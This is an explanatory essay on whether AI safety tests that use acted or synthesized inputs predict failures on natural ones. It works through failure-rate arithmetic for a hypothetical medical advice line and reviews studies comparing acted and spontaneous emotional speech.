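# Do Safety Tests Built from Acted or Synthesized Inputs Predict Failures on Natural Ones?

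## What would it mean for a staged test to predict real failures?

Developers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for safety by giving them inputs and judging their responses. Many of those inputs are created only for the test. Actors record voices, software generates speech, testers write prompts, and language models play the part of users. Developers use the results to predict how the system will behave when people use it for their own problems. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how closely the test inputs resemble what those people say and do, in the ways that affect the system's behavior.

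Suppose a company plans to use a voice assistant to answer a medical advice line. Before launch, it hires actors to play callers in distress and checks whether the assistant transfers each of them to a human. The actors sob and plead, and the assistant transfers nearly all of them. After launch, some callers cry much as the actors did, but one man asks in a flat voice how many sleeping pills are too many. A student wants help planning her week and mentions, twenty minutes in, that she has stopped eating. The company has less evidence about how the assistant will treat these two callers than about how it treats actors.

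The example is invented, but researchers have run similar tests. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice systems play a 911 dispatcher returning a dropped call. The caller cried while insisting that nothing was wrong, and every system ended the call in all five runs. Speech software produced the caller's voice, including the crying, and a language model wrote the lines after a fixed opening. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tests a case like the student's. It uses a fixed 21-turn conversation in which the user lets slip signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each too slight to signal a crisis alone. The study compares presenting the same signs all at once with spreading them over the conversation, and its results suggest that the way people communicate can affect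 whether they get appropriate support.

### Degrees of staging

A natural input is something a person says, writes or does for their own purposes, not for a test or a recording. An elicited (or induced) input is a real reaction provoked by a researcher, for example with a game, a film or a deliberately faulty machine. Researchers showed speakers film scenes to bring on the intended emotion for the recordings described in *The Jena Audiovisual Stimuli of Morphed Emotional Pseudospeech (JAVMEPS)*. An acted (or posed) input is an expression or role that someone performs on instruction. The performers need not be professionals, and in the research on positive emotion that *Good vibrations* reviews, they were often students. A synthesized input is machine-generated speech or text. "Staged" covers anything made for the test, whether acted, synthesized or written by a tester.

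The line between staged and natural inputs is not sharp. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, separate spontaneous expression, which reflects an emotion the speaker feels, from posed expression, which reflects an intention to convey one. They call the distinction "a matter of degree" because everyday speech often mixes the two. A real emergency caller may exaggerate to get an ambulance sooner, or hold back to avoid frightening a child in the room. Staging can also affect the words, the voice or both, as when a person reads lines that a machine wrote or a synthetic voice speaks words from a real call.

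Speech from a human is therefore not always a natural input, because anyone who reads a script is acting. *A New Emotion Database* (Douglas-Cowie, Cowie and Schröder, 2000) surveyed the recordings then available for research on emotional speech and found that most consisted of actors reading written text. In one Danish set, four actors read two words, nine sentences and two passages in five emotional states. A dataset's labels do not always show that the speech was acted. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2021) uses "spontaneous" for the improvised part of IEMOCAP, a standard collection of dialogues between professional actors, while *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) labels actors' improvisation "elicited". Under the definitions above, such improvisation is acting, because the actor plays a role on instruction.

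Testers have decent reasons to stage recordings. Natural ones raise privacy and copyright problems, and they come with background noise and badly placed microphones. It is less clear what testers lose by staging them.

### Four things a test may predict

A behavioural safety evaluation judges a system by what it does in response to chosen inputs. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes this as treating the system as a black box, as opposed to examining its internal processes. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system behave harmfully. The external validity of either is the degree to which its results hold outside the test conditions. A test can have external validity for some predictions and not others, and there are at least four things it might predict: that a failure can happen, how often it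 happens, which of two systems fails more, and which kinds of failure occur.

One reproducible failure is enough to show that a system can fail in a given way, even if an actor or a piece of software supplied the input. Whether any real user would ever supply a similar input remains open. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a clean result cannot show that a system never fails, because one that fails very rarely will also usually pass. The dispatcher experiment is strong evidence that a system can fail, but it does not measure the share of real emergency calls that would end the same way.

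Estimating how often a system will fail requires a different kind of test from finding its faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, in which testers favour hard and suspicious cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, in which they treat the system as if it were already in use and ask how likely it is to fail. Fault counts can be a badly misleading guide to how often failures occur. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

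A staged test can rank two systems correctly even if it gets both of their failure rates wrong. If actors are harder to understand than real callers, and equally so for both assistants, the test will still rank the better assistant first. But the two rates must measure comparable things. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate, that doesn't show the new drug is better. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point about attack success rates, the fraction of red-team attacks that a judge counts as successful. They treat each rate as an estimate for some population of attacks, with its own goals, conditions and criterion of success, and argue that many published comparisons use rates from populations that are not alike.

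A failure rate also doesn't identify the kind of failure. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) compares nine language models that had to return data in a prescribed format. Models with overlapping failure rates fell into four groups with different dominant errors, such as wrapping the data in stray formatting or breaking length limits. The mix of errors also varied with the task. This matters for the advice line too, because an assistant that hangs up on one distressed caller in fifty needs quite different repairs from one that gives the wrong dosage equally often.

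### Wrong shares and wrong rates

Of the four predictions, frequency is the one that lends itself to calculation. Sort the inputs into types. The failure rate in use is then the sum, over all types, of the share of that type in use times the failure rate on that type:

failure rate in use = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K

Here p_k is the probability that an input belongs to type k, and θ_k is the probability that the system fails on an input of that type. Reliability engineers call the list of p_k values the operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to systems that combine several language models.

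A staged test can get the share of each kind of case wrong, or the failure rate on each kind, or both. In the advice line example, suppose 40% of callers in distress show it openly and 60% mask it, and the assistant fails to pass on 2% of the open callers and 30% of the masked ones. The failure rate in use for callers in distress is then 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30%, or 18.8%.

Now suppose the company's staged set contains 90% open distress and 10% masked, perhaps because people expect open distress from an actor. Suppose also that the assistant fails on each type exactly as often with actors as with real callers. The test gives a failure rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%, about a quarter of the true rate. Anyone who learns the true shares from call records can reweight the old results and recover 18.8% without running another test. Zhao describes testers who deliberately oversample the cases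 most likely to fail, then correct the weights afterwards.

A different staged set has the right shares, 40% and 60%, but the actors who play masked distress let a tremor into their voices that real callers suppress. The assistant picks up the tremor and fails on only 10% of these calls. The overall failure rate on the test is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.8%. Call records can't correct this estimate, because no choice of shares can bring a weighted average of 2% and 10% above 10%. The company would need evidence about how the assistant treats real people who hide their distress.

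| Calls | Open distress | Masked distress | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 40% of calls, 2% fail | 60% of calls, 30% fail | 18.8% |
| Staged, wrong shares | 90% of calls, 2% fail | 10% of calls, 30% fail | 4.8% |
| Staged, wrong rates | 40% of calls, 2% fail | 60% of calls, 10% fail | 6.8% |

The wrong shares of open and masked callers can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival to the company's assistant fails on 6% of open callers and 10% of masked ones. On the staged set, where 90% of callers are open about their distress, the rival fails 6.4% of the time and the company's assistant 4.8%, so the rival looks worse. In use, the rival would fail 8.4% of the time and the company's assistant 18.8%. If one assistant had been better on both types of caller, it would have ranked first whatever the shares.

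A real system's estimated failure rate can change greatly with the assumed mix of inputs. Tunctürk and colleagues tested a small open-weight model on reading hazard statements from chemical records. It made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with a single statement and failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. Those counts imply a failure rate of about 34% if four-fifths of the substances in use have several statements, and about 9% if only one-fifth do. These shares are often guesses. Tunctürk and colleagues stated theirs as assumptions instead of estimating them from a log, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), lacking real usage data, bases its weights on the sizes of benchmark datasets. Measured shares can differ widely between acted and natural inputs. In the material that Deschamps-Berger and colleagues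 used, 48% of the actors' improvised utterances were labeled "neutral", compared with almost 80% of the callers' segments from a French medical emergency line.

Whether an error counts as wrong shares or wrong rates depends on how finely the tester sorts the calls. If the tester splits masked distress into calls with a tremor and calls without one, the second error becomes a case of wrong shares, since the actors supplied only calls with a tremor. Reweighting still fails, because the staged set has no calls without a tremor to weight up. A system may also handle inputs differently even when they look like a single type to the tester. Zhao points out that a test that uses one wording of a request can miss failures on other wordings, and cites an experiment in which the accuracy of one language model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning.

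### Why zero failures in one population do not limit another

If the assistant handles enough staged calls without an error, the result puts an upper limit on its failure rate for calls of that kind, but not for real calls. Kaur points out that all the failures could lie among inputs that make up almost none of the test population and almost all of the real one. The system would then pass the test nearly every time and fail nearly every user. The test results can't rule this out, so any limit on the real rate has to come from an assumption that links the two populations. For the advice line, the assumption might be that the staged set includes every type of call that occurs in use, and that the assistant fails on real calls of each type no more often than on acted ones. That is a substantial assumption, and the company can check it only by looking at some real calls.

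In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming set. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but it gave 35 in 375 (9.3%) when he used machine translations of the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The 9.3% is uncertain because a small classifier labelled the responses and Gaikwad had no check on its errors. Both sets were also staged, so the gap is between languages, not between staged and natural inputs. The same reasoning applies, though, because the English result was correct for English but didn't establish how the model would behave in the other five languages. Gaikwad calls this the internal-validity trap and finds it in medicine as well. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, mostly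 on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Even a test that draws on the right population can miss failures because it is too small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that users often send orders of magnitude more queries than testers do.

### Why emotional speech is a useful case

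Researchers who study emotion in the voice have compared staged and natural speech for decades. They have argued about using actors, who are convenient but may not sound like people who feel the emotion. A safety tester might question staged inputs for much the same reason. Douglas-Cowie and colleagues wrote in 2000 that proposals based on acted emotion "need to be tested against natural material".

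The field also has good tools for the comparison. Researchers can measure pitch, speech rate and voice quality, and listeners can judge clips without knowing their source. Juslin and colleagues use both methods on a database of 1,877 clips from 23 sources, testing separately whether listeners can tell spontaneous from posed speech and whether the two differ acoustically. It is less clear which features of a typed prompt could be measured in the same way.

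Natural recordings seldom capture strong emotion. Douglas-Cowie and colleagues recorded students arguing about subjects that provoked them, and some who later reported very negative attitudes had smiled throughout. Recorded conversations with friends and colleagues contained almost nothing but mild emotion. To find stronger emotion, the researchers searched television broadcasts for four months and found 45 they could use, each with about two strongly emotional episodes. Actors produce strong emotion on request, so studies have often compared intense acted speech with mild natural speech.

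## How does acted emotional speech differ from spontaneous speech?

Exaggeration explains only part of the difference researchers have found between acted and spontaneous emotional speech. Critics of acted recordings often say that actors sound angrier, or more desperate in grief, than people who really feel those emotions. A tester might correct that by asking the actors to hold back, but the other differences would remain.

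### What researchers measure in a voice

Fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, is the number of times per second that the vocal cords open and close during speech, measured in hertz (Hz). Stevens (1971), in *Sources of Inter- and Intra-Speaker Variability in the Acoustic Properties of Speech*, reports that fundamental frequency generally rises in fear and anger, perhaps because the muscles of the larynx tighten, and falls in sorrow.

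A pitch contour is the path pitch takes through a phrase. Stevens gives contours for one speaker in four emotional situations. In neutral speech the pitch changes slowly and smoothly. In anger it is higher throughout, with a clear peak on one or two syllables. In sorrow it is almost flat, and in fear it sometimes moves rapidly up and down or jumps between syllables. Researchers often reduce a contour to one number, the standard deviation of the fundamental frequency, which is low for a monotonous voice and high for a lively one.

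A breathy voice and a creaky one at the same pitch differ in voice quality. A voice sounds breathy when the vocal cords are held apart and air leaks through, and it can creak when they are held close together. Researchers can measure the difference in a voiced sound's harmonics, which are multiples of its fundamental frequency, and in its formants, which are the frequency bands that the throat and mouth strengthen. In breathy speech, the fundamental is strong compared with the harmonics above it, and the lowest formant covers a wider band.

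Acoustic intensity is the physical strength of the sound, in decibels. It differs from emotion intensity, which listeners rate. The measured value of acoustic intensity also depends on the microphone and the speaker's distance from it, so a studio recording is hard to compare with an old radio tape. Speech rate is the number of syllables per second with pauses included, and articulation rate leaves the pauses out.

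Arousal, psychologists' term for how agitated a person is, affects most of these measures at once. Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2011), in *Authentic and play-acted vocal emotion expressions reveal acoustic differences*, expected an aroused voice to have a higher and more variable pitch, more energy at high frequencies, narrower formants and a faster pace. If actors only exaggerate, their speech should differ from spontaneous speech in all of these ways.

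### From a radio announcer to the laboratory

In May 1937 the Chicago radio reporter Herb Morrison was describing the landing of the airship Hindenburg when it caught fire. According to the US National Archives' *Scenes From Hell*, he lost his professional manner and burst into exclamations, but kept recording as he struggled to compose himself. Williams and Stevens (1972), in *Emotions and Speech*, compared his recording with an actor's simulation of the same situation.

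Morrison's pitch rose and varied more after the crash. Ruiz, Legros and Guell (1990), in *Voice analysis to predict the psychological or physical state of a speaker*, give his median pitch as 166 Hz before the crash and 196 Hz after it. The range that held the middle 80% of his pitch widened from 124–196 Hz to 152–260 Hz. Jürgens and colleagues report that the actor's pitch showed the effects of arousal more strongly than Morrison's, in both level and variation.

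This comparison covers only two men, and Williams and Stevens found that the acoustic marks of an emotion were not always consistent from one speaker to another. Some of the gap may therefore come from individual differences between Morrison and this particular actor. Real emotion can also produce a larger change than Morrison's. Ruiz and colleagues also list a civilian pilot whose median pitch rose from 208 Hz to 432 Hz when his flight ran into the trouble that ended in a crash.

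To compare more speakers under the same conditions, researchers have to provoke the emotion themselves, so the "real" speech is elicited, not natural. In *Real vs. acted emotional speech*, Wilting, Krahmer and Swerts (2006) filmed 50 people at Tilburg University, none of them professional actors, as they read 40 sentences aloud. Ten read a set that began neutrally and grew more and more cheerful, and ten read one that grew more and more gloomy, which is a standard way to change someone's mood. Another ten read the gloomy set while acting happy, and ten read the cheerful set while acting unhappy. The last ten read neutral sentences.

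Everyone then rated their own mood from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Those who had read cheerful sentences without acting averaged 5.65, and those who had read gloomy ones without acting averaged 3.85. Those who had acted happy averaged 4.77 and those who had acted unhappy averaged 4.92, both close to the neutral readers' average of 4.95. Wilting and colleagues concluded that the actors did not feel the emotions they performed. But the actors' sentences conveyed the opposite mood to the one they acted, so the effects of the acting and the sentences may have cancelled out. With only ten people in each group, the only statistically reliable difference was between the cheerful and gloomy groups that read without acting.

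Forty other people watched each speaker's last sentence on film and rated the speaker's mood on the same scale. They rated speakers acting unhappy as unhappier than those who really were (2.54 against 3.06), but rated acted and real happiness almost the same (4.86 and 4.81). They watched without sound because the words would have revealed the mood. The experiment is therefore evidence that people overact unhappiness with their faces, but it didn't test whether they also do so with their voices.

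Audibert, Aubergé and Rilliard (2008), in *How we are not equally competent for discriminating acted from spontaneous expressive speech*, compared actors' performed emotional speech with the same actors' spontaneous speech. The speakers believed they were trying out language software that recognised speech, but a researcher was controlling it and manipulated their results to provoke good feelings and then bad ones. They could use only a few commands, such as French colour words and "next page", so listeners could not tell their mood from the words. Immediately afterwards, the speakers who were actors used the same commands to perform the feelings they had just reported. The researchers then played 33 listeners 24 pairs of recordings from four actors and asked which recording in each pair was spontaneous.

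78% of the listeners could tell acted from spontaneous recordings by sound alone more than half the time. This is much weaker evidence than a 78% accuracy rate would be, because a person guessing at random would also be right more than half the time in a little under half of all attempts. Individual scores ranged from 32.7% to 80.6%, so some listeners were good at telling the recordings apart and others scored at or below chance. One of the four actors was easier to identify as acting than the other three.

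Listeners could tell acted speech partly by its exaggeration. An earlier panel had rated how intense each recording sounded, and listeners tended to do best on pairs whose acted version was much more intense (a correlation of 0.745 for sound alone). But in one pair with equally intense versions, 62.1% of the answers were correct, and in another, where the acted version was 16.6% more intense, only 40.9% were. The same researchers measured 12 of the pairs in *Prosodic Correlates of Acted vs. Spontaneous Discrimination of Expressive Speech* (2010). Differences in pitch level correlated with differences in perceived intensity but did not account for all the variation in listeners' success. The acted versions also varied more in pitch, as the actor's imitation of Morrison had.

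### Radio interviews and their re-enactments

Jürgens and colleagues at the German Primate Center in Göttingen have made the most detailed comparisons of acted and spontaneous emotional speech. They searched a radio archive for interviews in which people spoke with anger, fear, sadness or joy. Some were parents talking about the death of a child, and others were furious about an injustice or afraid of a current threat. The researchers cut 80 fragments from 78 speakers, on average less than two seconds long, and avoided words that would identify the emotion. One sad fragment translates as "I have known him for 43 years".

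Forty-two actors, most of them professionals, then re-enacted the passages. Each received a transcript and a description of the situation and emotion, but never heard the original recording. The actors could repeat a performance as often as they liked and choose the version they preferred. They did not know which few words the researchers would cut out and use. Because many of the interviews had taken place outdoors, the researchers also recorded some actors outdoors so that background noise would not reveal which recordings were acted.

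This procedure gives an actor less reason to exaggerate the emotion than the usual one, in which a researcher asks for a single sentence in an angry voice. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found exaggerated acting partly because of how they prompted the actors. They also suspect that moods induced in a laboratory are mild, which would make any acted emotion seem strong by comparison.

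The actors' pitch varied more than the interviewees', with a standard deviation about 8 Hz higher on average than in the matching interview fragment. The actors' vowels also had stronger low harmonics and a broader first formant, which the researchers interpret as possible signs of a breathier voice. But the actors did not sound like more agitated versions of the interviewees. The two groups did not differ detectably in average pitch or speed, and arousal should produce a narrower first formant.

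This conclusion calls for some caution because the same analysis of vowels found no overall difference between the four emotions, although anger and sadness usually differ clearly in pitch. If it missed that difference, it might also have missed some exaggeration. This is less of a concern after a later study of the same interviews, *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* (Jürgens, Grass and colleagues, 2015), which measured the vowels again with fewer measures and more speakers. This time average pitch did differ between emotions, but it still did not differ between the interviewees and the actors.

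### What listeners notice and how they respond

Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013), in *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*, played the fragments to 120 people, 40 each in Germany, Romania and Indonesia. The Romanian and Indonesian listeners spoke no German. For each fragment, listeners chose one of the four emotions and judged whether the speaker was authentic or acting.

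Listeners correctly identified whether a clip was acted 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Germans did slightly better than the others, at 62.4%. Listeners in all three countries tended to judge clips authentic, accepting about 68% of the interview clips and half of the acted ones.

Even so, they recognised anger better when it was acted and sadness better when it was authentic, with no reliable difference for fear or joy. The study's estimates imply that the odds of a correct answer were almost four times as high for acted anger as for authentic anger, and about 1.8 times as high for authentic sadness as for acted sadness. The pattern was similar in all three countries, so it does not depend on understanding German or on knowing how German actors perform.

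Listeners may have recognized acted anger better because they leaned towards answering "anger" for acted clips in general, not because the actors expressed it more clearly. This bias appeared in every country, and it would make listeners right more often when a clip really was angry. Jürgens and colleagues later proposed that the livelier pitch of acted speech causes the bias, because people associate variable pitch with anger and flat pitch with sadness. That would explain both results, but they did not test it by changing only the pitch of a clip.

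Drolet, Schubotz and Fischer (2012), in *Authenticity affects the recognition of emotions in speech*, also found that authentic recordings produced more activity than acted ones in listeners' medial prefrontal cortex, part of a network that people use to think about other minds. The researchers suggest that listeners draw more on memories of their own experiences when they judge authentic speech. The scans cannot confirm this, but they support the view that people respond differently to the two kinds of recording.

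Comparing the responses to acted and natural recordings is a better check on staged test inputs than asking people whether the acted ones sound real. About half of the acted clips would have passed as real with any given listener, yet as a group they drew different answers than the interviews did. In the advice line example, the company's staff might find the actors' calls entirely convincing, but the actors' livelier pitch could still make a sad caller sound angry to whoever answers. Researchers have also made this comparison with software that detects emotion.

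### Trained and untrained actors

It is unclear whether hiring better actors would close the gap. Many professionals learn to draw on their own feelings, which could make their performances more lifelike. But they also learn to project their voices in a theatre, and that training could affect how they sound even off stage.

Jürgens and colleagues tested both ideas in 2015. They reused the 80 interview fragments and the actors' versions, and asked 39 people without professional training to re-enact the same passages. They had told the trained actors to imagine the situation and not to use a stage voice. Each of 128 German-speaking listeners then heard 60 clips, 20 from each group of speakers.

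| Speakers | Clips judged authentic | Emotion named correctly | Pitch variability (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio interviewees | 72.7% | 46% | 23 Hz |
| Trained actors | 42.5% | 45% | 31 Hz |
| Non-actors | 50.9% | 43% | 33 Hz |

Training did not make the actors' speech more like the interviewees' speech, and may have made it less like it. The actors' first formant in the vowel "a" was broader than that of both other groups, and listeners recognized their speech as acted more often. Jürgens and colleagues recommend using recordings from daily life where researchers can get them, and non-actors where they can't.

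The non-actors also differed from the interviewees. Their pitch varied as much as the trained actors', and the balance between their harmonics differed from the interviewees' in the opposite direction from the trained actors'. Listeners recognised sadness less well in both groups of performers than in the interviews. A company that replaced its professional actors with volunteers might get calls that more people believe, without removing the difference in pitch that seems to sway listeners.

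The difference in pitch may come from reading aloud rather than acting, a possibility that Jürgens and colleagues raise but leave open. None of the performers had to memorize their lines, and people reading aloud use a different intonation from people talking. If reading is the cause, testers could have actors learn the situation and find their own words, but this would not help if the cause is performing.

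### How far the results reach

Sounds without words can differ in the opposite direction, with the acted version less intense. In *Pupil dilation reflects the authenticity of received nonverbal vocalizations* (2021), listeners rated authentic laughs and cries as more arousing than acted ones (4.10 versus 3.03 on average) and more contagious (4.38 versus 3.38). *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying* (2021) reports the same pattern, but most of its participants took part in both studies, so it adds little independent support. Lavan, Scott and McGettigan (2015) found that spontaneous laughter was higher in pitch and longer than faked laughter. An actor on the advice line might therefore speak with too much melody but sob with too little force, so telling the actor to hold back would improve the speech but make the sobs less realistic.

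The "real" recordings may not have been entirely natural either. Morrison was a broadcaster at work, Wilting and colleagues' participants sat in front of a camera, and Audibert and colleagues' speakers were giving commands to a machine. The people in the German interviews knew that a reporter was recording them, so they may have thought about how they came across. Jürgens and colleagues left out talk shows for this reason, but accept that they could not exclude self-presentation completely. Some interviewees were also remembering an event rather than living through it. The researchers classified the emotion from the situation, counting talk of a loss as sadness, and did not measure what the speaker felt.

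It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. A man who exaggerates his anger for the radio sounds more like an actor than he would at home, which would make the measured gap between acted and spontaneous speech too small. A mother who keeps her voice steady for the microphone sounds flatter than she would in private, which would make the gap too large. A tester cannot learn from any of these studies how either speaker would sound on a call they believed was confidential.

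The German group recorded many people, but used different people for the acted and interview speech, so ordinary differences between voices could affect the results. Audibert and colleagues avoided that problem by recording each person both ways, but they had only four speakers, who said single words and one short command. Acted speech had more variable pitch in both sets of recordings and in the comparison with Morrison, so that finding has stronger support than any one of the studies could give it.

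The results differ on average pitch, which was higher for the actors in the two smaller comparisons and no different in the German ones. Emotional intensity may be the reason. An actor who expresses more anger than the person in the real recording will probably speak at a higher pitch, even if acting itself has no effect on the voice. To separate the effect of acting from that of intensity, researchers have to compare acted and spontaneous clips that are equally intense, as Juslin and colleagues did with their pooled database.

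## Does the difference remain when intensity is matched?

When acted and spontaneous clips are equally intense, listeners still find the spontaneous ones more genuine, but the acoustic differences that remain are fairly few and vary by emotion. How a tester should respond depends on how much of the original gap came from the acting and how much from the choice of recordings.

### Stronger emotion and cleaner sound

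Actors usually express stronger emotion than the people in natural recordings, and they tend to perform in a quiet room. A direct comparison of acted and spontaneous recordings therefore can't separate the effect of acting from the effects of emotional intensity and recording conditions.

Strong and mild emotion would sound different even if nobody acted. Juslin and colleagues point out that one emotion at two intensities can differ more acoustically than two emotions at the same intensity. They also draw on a model by the psychologist Robert Plutchik, in which emotions become more distinct as they get stronger. Spontaneous speech might then seem to lack distinct emotions only because the emotion in the recordings is mild.

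Three speech experts and three students rated the intensity of all 1,877 clips in the pooled database from 0 to 4. Each clip was a single sentence in English, French, German, Dutch or Swedish. The acted clips averaged 1.58 and the spontaneous ones 1.28, a gap of 0.39 standard deviations. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a random acted clip would sound more intense than a random spontaneous one about 61% of the time. The acted clips also had slightly better sound quality (2.91 against 2.75, again out of 4), and the emotion was slightly harder to infer from their words.

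The gap in intensity is probably larger in ordinary recordings. Juslin and colleagues picked acted clips at random, but when a spontaneous dataset contained hours of unedited speech, they looked for the passages most likely to contain emotion. *Subjective Evaluation of Basic Emotions from Audio–Visual Data* (2022) cites a test in which acted emotions also came across as stronger than real ones, for both Dutch and Pakistani speakers.

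### How genuine equally intense clips sound

Juslin and colleagues expected acted and spontaneous speech to sound equally genuine once they had matched the clips for intensity. They first removed 106 clips with very poor sound and 781 that raters had heard as unemotional. They then set out to draw 20 spontaneous and 20 acted clips at random from the remaining 990 at each of three intensity levels. No sentence could appear twice, because a repeated sentence would suggest to listeners that speakers were acting. Only 17 high-intensity acted clips met that condition, so the final set had 117 clips.

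Thirty-two students rated each clip from 0 (not a genuine emotion at all) to 4 (completely genuine). The spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and the acted ones 2.66, so the prediction was wrong. The students also rated strong clips as slightly more genuine (3.27) than medium or mild ones (2.96 and 2.99). If listeners recognized acting by its exaggeration, the strong clips should have sounded the least genuine. Juslin and colleagues speculate that listeners think intense emotion is hard to fake.

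The matching was imperfect because, among the strong clips, the spontaneous ones had poorer sound than the acted ones (2.50 against 3.31) and more revealing words (1.52 against 0.48, on another scale from 0 to 4). Listeners might have taken background noise as a sign of a real recording. But across all 117 clips, the genuineness ratings barely correlated with sound quality (−0.06) or with how revealing the words were (0.09), so neither is likely to be the main explanation.

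A more serious limitation is that the statistical test treated the listeners, not the clips, as the sample. Juslin and colleagues chose this method because it was more sensitive. It supports the conclusion that other listeners would hear the same difference in these clips, but it gives less assurance that listeners would hear it in a new set of clips.

The matching also removed cases that matter to a safety tester. The 781 unemotional clips made up 42% of the database, and unemotional speech can be even more common in real use, as on the French emergency line described earlier. The matching would probably have discarded a clip of the man who asks the medical advice line, in a flat voice, about sleeping pills. The experiment compared acted and real emotion that listeners could hear, so its result may not apply to distress they can't hear.

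### What remains in the sound

To find out what listeners might be hearing, Juslin and colleagues measured all the clips with software and reduced 88 acoustic measures to 13. They then compared 211 spontaneous and 217 acted clips with the same emotion and intensity. They required at least ten clips of each kind per comparison, which left anger, fear, happiness and sadness at low intensity, and all of these except fear at medium intensity. There were too few strong clips to compare, so the acoustic test leaves out the strong emotions that researchers usually ask actors to perform.

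Acted clips had a higher average pitch at both intensities. The comparisons in the previous section gave conflicting results on pitch, possibly because of differences in intensity. The matched clips suggest that intensity does not fully explain the pitch difference. But Juslin and colleagues regard such an overall shift as weak evidence, because differences in speaker, language or recording conditions can also cause one.

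They give more weight to changes in how emotions differ from one another. Suppose angry people speak much faster than sad people in real life, but actors perform both emotions at about the same speed. Someone who learned to recognize emotions from actors would wrongly conclude that speed doesn't help distinguish anger from sadness. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of emotion on speed depends on whether the speaker is acting.

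Juslin and colleagues found interactions for five of the 13 measures at low intensity and three at medium intensity. If acting made no difference to the pattern, 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two such results by chance, so some of the eight are probably real. Follow-up tests located the main differences:

| Emotion intensity | Emotion | Difference between acted and spontaneous clips |
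|---|---|---|
| Low | Happiness | Acted clips had more variable pitch and longer voiced stretches |
| Low | Fear | Acted clips had a wider range of loudness |
| Low | Anger | Spontaneous clips were faster |
| Medium | Happiness | Pitch rose more steeply in spontaneous clips |
| Medium | Anger | Acted clips had more jitter (irregularity from one vocal cord cycle to the next) |
| Medium | Sadness | Spontaneous clips had a wider range of loudness |

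A random acted clip of mild happiness has a 72% chance of having more variable pitch than a random spontaneous one, and the equivalent figures for the other differences run from 66% to 81%. These figures are probably too high, because they come from the comparisons that passed a significance test, and some of the groups were small.

The differences also vary by emotion and intensity rather than forming a single style of acting. Loudness range was the only measure with an interaction at both intensities, and it was wider for actors in mild fear but narrower in moderate sadness. Acted pitch was reliably more variable only in mildly happy speech, although the German re-enactments of radio interviews had more variable pitch on average across four emotions. Differences in intensity may explain part of that earlier result. The studies also measured pitch variability differently. Juslin and colleagues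 used the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles, which is less sensitive than a standard deviation to a brief peak on one word.

For most measures, acting had no detectable effect on how emotions differed acoustically. Happy speech was higher in pitch than sad speech, for example, and angry speech was faster. With so few clips for some emotions, the test could have missed modest differences. But the results count against the view that emotions have distinct acoustic patterns only when actors perform them.

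### Strong emotion without actors

Some researchers have argued that a spontaneous voice conveys little more than how agitated the speaker is. To test this, Juslin and colleagues played the 60 spontaneous clips from their matched set to 17 students, who chose one of eight emotions or "other emotion" for each. On average, 72% of the students chose the most popular answer for a strong clip, compared with 58% for a medium clip and 46% for a mild one.

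Juslin and colleagues compare these figures with 11%, the share each of nine options would receive by chance. That baseline is too low, because they counted whichever answer was most popular. If 17 people chose at random among nine options, the most popular one would get roughly a quarter of the votes. Agreement on the strong clips was still far above that level.

They conclude that strong spontaneous speech conveys distinct emotions about as well as acted speech does. The comparison is indirect, because the students heard no acted clips and the figures for acted speech come from earlier reviews. Those reviews report how often listeners identified the emotion correctly, whereas this experiment measured how often listeners agreed with each other. For many of the spontaneous clips, nobody knew what the speaker had felt. The strong clips were mostly negative, with anger receiving 45% of the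 answers and happiness 3%, so the result may not hold for strong joy.

Intensity alone can distort a comparison, and the same figures show by how much. In a set with 50% strong, 30% medium and 20% mild clips, average agreement would be 63%. In a set with 5% strong, 25% medium and 70% mild clips, it would be 50%. Every clip behind these figures is spontaneous, so acting cannot explain the gap of 13 percentage points. If the first set were acted and the second spontaneous, the same gap might look like an effect of acting.

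In a later study, *Spontaneous vocal expressions from everyday life convey discrete emotions to listeners*, Juslin, Laukka and colleagues (2020) collected 384 clips in a field setting. Speakers rated the emotion they had felt, and other listeners rated the clips. Speakers and listeners agreed on the emotion five times as often as expected by chance, and more often when the emotion was strong. Emotional intensity was moderate to high in 73% of the clips, so strong natural emotion may be easier to find than earlier collections suggested, though this figure doesn't measure how common it is in everyday speech.

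In 41% of these clips, the speaker had felt a mixture of two emotions, and listeners usually heard only one. A caller to the advice line might be frightened and also angry about the long wait. If a company asks each actor to portray a single emotion, its test set will have no such calls at any intensity.

### Laughs, screams and cries

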